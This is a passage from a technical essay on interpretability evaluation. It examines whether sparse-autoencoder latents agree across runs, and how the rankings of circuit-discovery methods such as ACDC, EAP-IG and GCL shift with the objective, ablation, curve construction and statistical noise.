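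Latents can be correct even when runs disagree. If each run found a random quarter of the true features, two runs would share only about a quarter of their latents, though every latent would be correct. Paulo and Belrose found that many unshared latents had good explanations. But if each run drew at random from a fixed set of features, larger dictionaries should overlap more, and theirs overlapped less. Across nine runs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each of the other eight runs, this figure would be 0.58⁸, or about 1%. Some latents therefore seem to recur in nearly every run and others almost never, and the most frequently active latents tend to be shared.

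High agreement between runs does not show that the latents match the true features, either. In the "animal" and "dog" example, the sparsity penalty favours the same joint direction in every run, so two runs could have a pairwise MCC of 1 but an MCC of 0.85 with the true features.

Agreement between two runs limits how many of their latents can be correct. If two latents both have a signed similarity of at least c to the same true feature, their similarity to each other is at least 2c² − 1, which is 0.805 when c is 0.95. So if both runs recovered every true feature at 0.95, each feature's latent in one run would have a counterpart above 0.8 in the other. If such counterparts are missing, at least one of the runs failed to recover some true feature at 0.95.

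The 2026 conference version of *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency* (Song et al.) describes pairwise MCC as a reliable proxy for recovering the true features. In the experiment with 16 features, pairwise MCC and the score against the true features did end at similar values for both designs. But one design was almost perfect and the other was at chance level, and the two scores have to be close in both cases, because dictionaries that all match the true features must match each other, and random directions are as far from each other as from the true features. Only cases in between could separate the two scores.

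Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) describe one such case in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run, and found that the unstable ones concentrate in low-dimensional subspaces that do reappear. In their synthetic model, SAEs recover the right subspace but represent it with different latents in each run. Suppose one run covers a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Every similarity between the two runs is 0.71 in absolute value, so the pairwise MCC is 0.71 and no latent has a match at 0.9, even though both runs found the same plane.

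A score for subspaces avoids this. With each subspace spanned by r perpendicular unit vectors, the score is the sum of the squared similarities between all pairs of vectors across the two sets, divided by r. In the example, this is 4 × 0.5 / 2 = 1. Random subspaces of a D-dimensional space score r/D on average, so the score is informative only when r is much smaller than D. A complete dictionary usually spans the whole space and would then always score 1, so the researcher has to choose the group of latents before comparing the runs.

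## How the choice of score changes which method wins

Which method scores best at recovering a circuit can depend on what the methods optimise, how the experimenter draws the curve, and whether the score measures correct edges or correct behaviour. Some reversals in ranking are large and have a clear cause, but others are too small to distinguish from noise.

### Changing what the methods optimise

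Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two methods that select components instead of edges: Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), which uses gradients.

The table gives each method's edge AUROC against the published circuits, with replacement values taken from other prompts. The methods optimised either KL divergence from the full model or the task's own metric, such as the logit difference for IOI.

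| Task | Objective | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Task metric | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than | Task metric | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Docstring | Task metric | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

On IOI, switching to the task metric reverses the whole ranking of methods. Keeping KL divergence but replacing signals with zeros also puts HISP ahead of ACDC, by 0.792 to 0.539. HISP's score hardly changes in either case, so the rankings reverse mainly because ACDC does worse.

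The score is edge AUROC throughout, so these results show that ACDC is sensitive to its settings, not that two scores disagree about the same circuits. A claim that ACDC beats HISP on IOI is incomplete without the objective and the ablation. (ACDC's failures on the compiled networks, which also disappeared with zeros, had more to do with the reference circuits.)

One possible reason for ACDC's drop is that it deletes any edge whose removal improves the task metric, including the edges of negative heads. HISP takes the absolute value of each estimated effect, so a harmful component can rank as high as a helpful one. But negative heads cannot be the whole explanation, because Conmy and colleagues also tried a version of ACDC that keeps every edge with a large effect in either direction, and it did even worse on IOI.

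Counting nodes instead of edges makes less difference. With KL divergence and replacement values from other prompts, ACDC ranks first, Subnetwork Probing second and HISP third on all three tasks, whether the score counts nodes or edges.

Conmy and colleagues scored the same recovered circuits in two ways on the induction task. When they measured KL divergence against circuit size, ACDC had a slight advantage for circuits with more than 20 edges. Using the task's own loss instead gave very similar results.

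### Changing the points on the curve

In the experiments by Tan and colleagues on 16 small networks, EAP-IG has the highest median edge AUROC when the curve uses ten fixed circuit sizes. PGExplainer is second and Graph Circuit Learning (GCL) third. When the curve uses all available thresholds, ACDC ranks first, followed by EAP-IG, EAP and GCL, with PGExplainer fifth.

The results at single sizes suggest why ACDC gains. Its runs used 16 thresholds, so only the circuits those thresholds produced could be scored. With a limit of 2% of the edges, the largest circuit that fits may be much smaller than the limit. ACDC's median recall is 0.10 at that limit, compared with 0.50 for EAP-IG, and 0.76 at 5%, compared with 0.93. Using all thresholds removes this disadvantage because each circuit counts at its actual size.

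Either curve can favour some methods over others. The curve using fixed sizes penalises a method that produces few circuits. The curve using all thresholds gives methods that rank edges many more points on the curve than ACDC. Tan and colleagues use the ten fixed sizes as their main evaluation because every method then faces the same size limits, which is reasonable if users can keep only a fixed number of edges.

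The best method also depends on the edge budget. EAP has the highest median precision at 2% of the edges (0.633), EAP-IG at 5% (0.477) and ACDC at 10% (0.343).

The choice of curve can also change how useful part of a method appears. Preventing GCL from passing information between connected edges lowers its median AUROC by 0.020 when the curve uses ten sizes and by 0.087 when it uses all thresholds. These two drops are not perfectly comparable, because Tan and colleagues selected a different version of GCL for each kind of curve.

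Even the choice between mean and median can reverse a result. With all thresholds, EAP has a higher median than GCL (0.960 versus 0.945) but a lower mean (0.896 versus 0.914). EAP must do badly on some of the 16 networks, which the median doesn't show.

### Scoring edges or behaviour

The next table shows means over the same 16 networks. AUROC uses all thresholds, while average precision and CMD use the ten sizes. Lower CMD is better.

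| Method | Edge AUROC | Average precision | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.956 | 0.581 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.949 | 0.615 | 0.054 |
| GCL | 0.914 | 0.489 | 0.179 |
| EAP | 0.896 | 0.487 | 0.168 |
| PGExplainer | 0.879 | 0.553 | 0.105 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.847 | 0.509 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork Probing, nodes | 0.819 | 0.352 | 0.138 |

GCL ranks third by AUROC and last by CMD, while the edge version of Subnetwork Probing ranks sixth by AUROC and second by CMD. This is largely because GCL is trained on known circuits, while Subnetwork Probing is trained to preserve the model's output. Each does best on the score closest to its own objective, so the choice of score partly determines which kind of method wins.

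ACDC and EAP-IG are in the top three in every column. They swap places between AUROC and average precision, but the differences are small.

Tan and colleagues also report CPR, which ranks the methods in exactly the same order as CMD. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because in these networks each score can be calculated from the other. For every method, CPR and CMD add up to 0.999, the width of the interval from the smallest circuit size (0.001) to the full graph (1). This happens when faithfulness never exceeds 1, because the area under the curve (CPR) and the area between the curve and 1 (CMD) then add up to the width of the interval.

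In MIB, EAP ties with EAP-IG on CMD for IOI in GPT-2 Small but is far behind on CPR. On the IOI model with a known circuit, one version of EAP-IG also has a higher edge AUROC than EAP. Across these three scores, the size of EAP-IG's lead changes, but EAP never beats it.

SAEs show the same split between structure and behaviour, since the designs that rebuild activations best do not always recover the most true features.

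### Equal-sized circuits in the wrong order

Differences between methods can come from circuits of different sizes. Geng and colleagues removed that complication by comparing pairs of circuits with the same number of edges, or of heads in one task. They scored each circuit in two ways:

- faithfulness, the negative KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts
- agreement, the share of the full model's answers that the circuit reproduces on 100 other prompts.

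A pair of circuits is misranked if the circuit with lower agreement gets the better faithfulness score. For Greater-Than, any valid later year counts as correct when computing agreement. Agreement always uses resample ablation, while faithfulness uses resample, mean or zero ablation.

The first test used circuits made without any discovery method, by swapping edges in a reference circuit for edges outside it. With resampling for both scores, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on four tasks in pretrained language models, and 0.7% to 16.3% on ten InterpBench tasks. So the two scores can disagree even without a search.

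They then ran four discovery methods 30 times per task and compared the circuits each one returned. The table shows the percentage of pairs misranked on the four pretrained-model tasks: IOI, Greater-Than, docstring completion and predicting the letters of an acronym.

| Source of the circuits | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
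| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

These percentages measure how well faithfulness ranks each method's circuits, not how good the circuits are. EAP-IG has the highest percentage under resampling, but its IOI circuits had the highest average agreement of the four methods.

Zero ablation usually misranks the most pairs. For the edited Greater-Than circuits, it misranks 53.4% of pairs, compared with 4.4% for resampling. In IOI pairs that include the published circuit, however, mean ablation misranks 33.9% and zero ablation only 3.9%.

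Which formula ranks circuits correctly can also depend on the ablation. Geng and colleagues compared the published Greater-Than circuit with each of 30 circuits from ACDC. Under resampling, KL divergence misranked none of the 30 pairs and logit difference misranked all of them. Under zero ablation, the results were reversed. It would therefore be a mistake to recommend either formula without naming the ablation.

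The misranking rates don't measure how much worse the preferred circuit is. Under resampling, the median loss on the pretrained-model tasks is only 0.67 percentage points of agreement. On three of the four tasks, each circuit is scored on 300 answers (100 prompts, each with three sources of replacement values), so 0.67 points is two answers. Faithfulness misranked 959 of 5,316 pairs, but the loss was at least 5 points in only 36 of them (0.7% of all pairs). Under zero ablation, 506 pairs (9.5%) had a loss that large.

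The evidence that zero ablation can lead to a bad choice is therefore much stronger than the evidence that resampling often does. Among circuits from discovery methods, most of the pairs that resampling misranks hardly differ.

### Judging one ablation by another

Agreement is a questionable standard because Geng and colleagues also measure it under resampling. When faithfulness uses resampling too, the two scores differ only in their prompts and in what they compare. Faithfulness compares the whole output distribution, while agreement compares the top answer.

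Suppose each of two prompts has two possible answers, and the full model gives its preferred answer a probability of 90% on the first prompt and 52% on the second. Circuit B gives those answers 60% and 55%, and circuit W gives them 90% and 48%. B has the same top answer as the model on both prompts, and W on only the first. But KL divergence ranks W higher, with an average of 0.002 against 0.114 for B, because W's probabilities are much closer to the model's on average. Calling this a misranking assumes that the top answer matters more than the probabilities. That may be right for a classifier, but it is debatable for a language model that samples from its output distribution.

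When faithfulness uses zero ablation, the comparison is between two ablations. Suppose circuit A reproduces 95% of answers under resampling and 60% under zero ablation, while circuit B reproduces 90% and 80%. Resampling ranks A higher and zero ablation ranks B higher, so each picks the wrong circuit if the other is taken as the standard. The high rates in the zero column show that the two ablations order circuits differently, but not which order is closer to the true mechanism.

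Geng and colleagues offer some evidence for their standard. The ten InterpBench reference circuits have 97% to 100% agreement, the published IOI circuit has 99%, and agreement generally falls as more reference edges are replaced. But the published docstring circuit has only 34%, and three of the four discovery methods score higher on average. Either that circuit is poor or resampling disturbs it badly, and we can't tell which from agreement. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect agreement would not prove that a circuit is the right mechanism.

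A fairer test would measure agreement under each ablation and report all combinations. If zero-ablation faithfulness ranked circuits incorrectly under every ablation except zero ablation, that would be strong evidence against it.

### Restoring the original signals

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking partly to "context distortion", in which ablation gives the retained components inputs they do not normally receive. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least 0.5 points. For each pair, they restored the full model's signals on some of the ablated connections, without changing either circuit. In 96 cases, they found a set of connections that made faithfulness rank the circuit with higher agreement above the other on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the receiving components, typically just one,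 was enough.

This shows that the order depends on what the ablated connections carry, and that the effect holds on new prompts. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original misrankings, because the search could try up to 50 sets per pair. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of reversing the order for some unrelated reason, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time. The attempts were not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but Geng and colleagues did not run matched random controls to measure it.

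A good control would apply the same search to pairs that faithfulness had ordered correctly. If restoring signals reversed those pairs just as often, the 96 successes would show only that the order is easy to disturb. Restored signals can also carry information that the circuit could not have computed, so Geng and colleagues present restoration as a diagnosis rather than a new score.

### Telling a reversal from noise

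A reversal occurs when method A beats method B on one score and B beats A on another. Showing a reversal requires both leads to be larger than chance would produce, and several features of these experiments make that hard to establish.

Small differences between circuits are hard to detect with few prompts. Suppose only circuit B agrees with the model on 3% of prompts, only circuit W agrees on 2%, and the two circuits do equally well on the rest. B's true agreement rate is one percentage point higher, but with 100 prompts and one answer per prompt, W would still come out ahead about a quarter of the time. A score that always preferred B would then appear to misrank those pairs. Geng and colleagues required no minimum difference in agreement when they calculated the misranking rates, so some of the misrankings probably arose this way.

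Ties can make the misranking rate look low, because Geng and colleagues keep tied pairs in the total. On InterpBench, faithfulness misranks only 2.5% of EAP-IG's pairs under resampling, but on seven of the ten tasks, EAP-IG's circuits average 100.00% agreement, so almost every pair is tied. On the other three tasks, the rate is 8.2%. A report should give the number of ties and the misranking rate among the remaining pairs.

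Pairs of circuits are also not independent observations. Thirty circuits make 435 pairs, and each circuit is in 29 of them, so one badly misjudged circuit could produce a misranking rate of nearly 7% on its own. A bootstrap, which recalculates a result on data resampled with replacement, would overstate the precision if it resampled pairs. Geng and colleagues resample prompts instead and treat their pooled rates as descriptions of these particular circuits. Drawing conclusions about new runs or tasks would require resampling runs or tasks.

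The small number of tasks is usually the main limit on how confidently methods can be ranked. On the four pretrained-model tasks, average agreement is 78.8% for EAP-IG's circuits and 78.7% for ACDC's. EAP-IG leads by 3.35 points on IOI and 1.01 on Greater-Than, and trails by 1.49 on docstring completion and 2.50 on acronyms. Without IOI, ACDC has the higher average. In a task-level bootstrap, which draws four tasks from these four with replacement, EAP-IG leads in 140 of the 256 equally likely draws, or 55%, which is close to chance.

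Even winning every task is weak evidence that a method is better when there are only four tasks. If two methods are equally good, the probability that one of them wins all four is 2 × 0.5⁴, or 12.5%. Winning every task is significant at the 5% level only if there are at least six. With 16 tasks, a method has to win at least 13 to reach that level.

Variation between random seeds shows how much a method's score changes on the same networks, not whether a small lead would hold on others. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, ACDC's median AUROC is 0.004 higher than EAP-IG's and varies by only 0.001 between seeds, but every seed uses the same 16 networks. GCL's scores vary far more between networks than between seeds. To judge a small lead, one should take the difference between the two methods on each network and resample the networks.

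Rank correlation summarises how far two scores agree about a whole list of methods. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's ranks on the two scores. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For the seven methods in the table of means, ρ is 0.25 between AUROC and CMD, and 0.68 between average precision and either of them. With seven methods, ρ has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so even 0.68 could be chance. The coefficient also gives a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as a swap at the top, so it should accompany the actual ranking.

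By these standards, the reversal between GCL and the edge version of Subnetwork Probing is fairly convincing. The gaps are large on both scores, and the reversal goes in the direction we would expect from how the methods are trained. The reversal between ACDC and EAP-IG is much less certain, because the gaps are only 0.007 in AUROC and 0.034 in average precision, over 16 networks.

### Choosing a score in advance or reporting several

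Fixing one score in advance prevents researchers from choosing a flattering one afterwards. Choosing a version of a method after seeing the test results can be similarly misleading, as the example of GCL shows. Tan and colleagues tried 46 versions of GCL and picked one by cross-validation, which tests each version on training networks that weren't used to fit it. On the test networks, that version's median AUROC was slightly below PGExplainer's 0.950. The version with the best test result had 0.962, so choosing it after seeing the test results would have put GCL ahead of PGExplainer.

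Using a single score can also hide a method's weaknesses. AUROC alone would not show GCL's poor CMD, and CMD alone would not show how few of the reference edges a circuit contains.

Reporting several scores avoids this problem but lets almost every method look good on at least one of them. If seven methods were equally good and five scores were independent, any given method would come first on at least one score 54% of the time. A paper could use the results from Tan and colleagues to promote any of three methods. ACDC has the best CMD, EAP-IG has the best average precision, and EAP narrowly has the best median recall among circuits no larger than the reference.

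Agreement among several scores is not independent confirmation, because the scores tend to be wrong on the same comparisons. Geng and colleagues compared KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference on the same pairs of discovered circuits from the pretrained models. Across the three ablations, each score misranked 27% to 29% of the comparisons. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong together about 2% of the time, but they were wrong together 8.5% of the time. In another 43% of comparisons, one or two of the scores ranked the worse circuit higher, so a researcher could often choose a score that favors the circuit they prefer.

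A sensible compromise is to name one main score before running the comparison, and a few secondary ones that measure different things. When a reference circuit is available, average precision and CMD would make a reasonable pair, since average precision measures edges and CMD measures behaviour. CPR would add little to CMD unless some circuits overshoot the full model. The plan should also fix the objective each method optimises, the ablation, the circuit sizes and how results are averaged, because changing any of these can reverse a ranking even when the same main score is used. Any tuning should use tasks separate from those in the comparison.

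The results should include every planned score for every task, even where the scores disagree. For someone who wants to know which edges a model uses, GCL's higher AUROC than Subnetwork Probing is relevant, although GCL's average precision is slightly lower. For someone who wants a small circuit that behaves like the model, Subnetwork Probing is clearly better.
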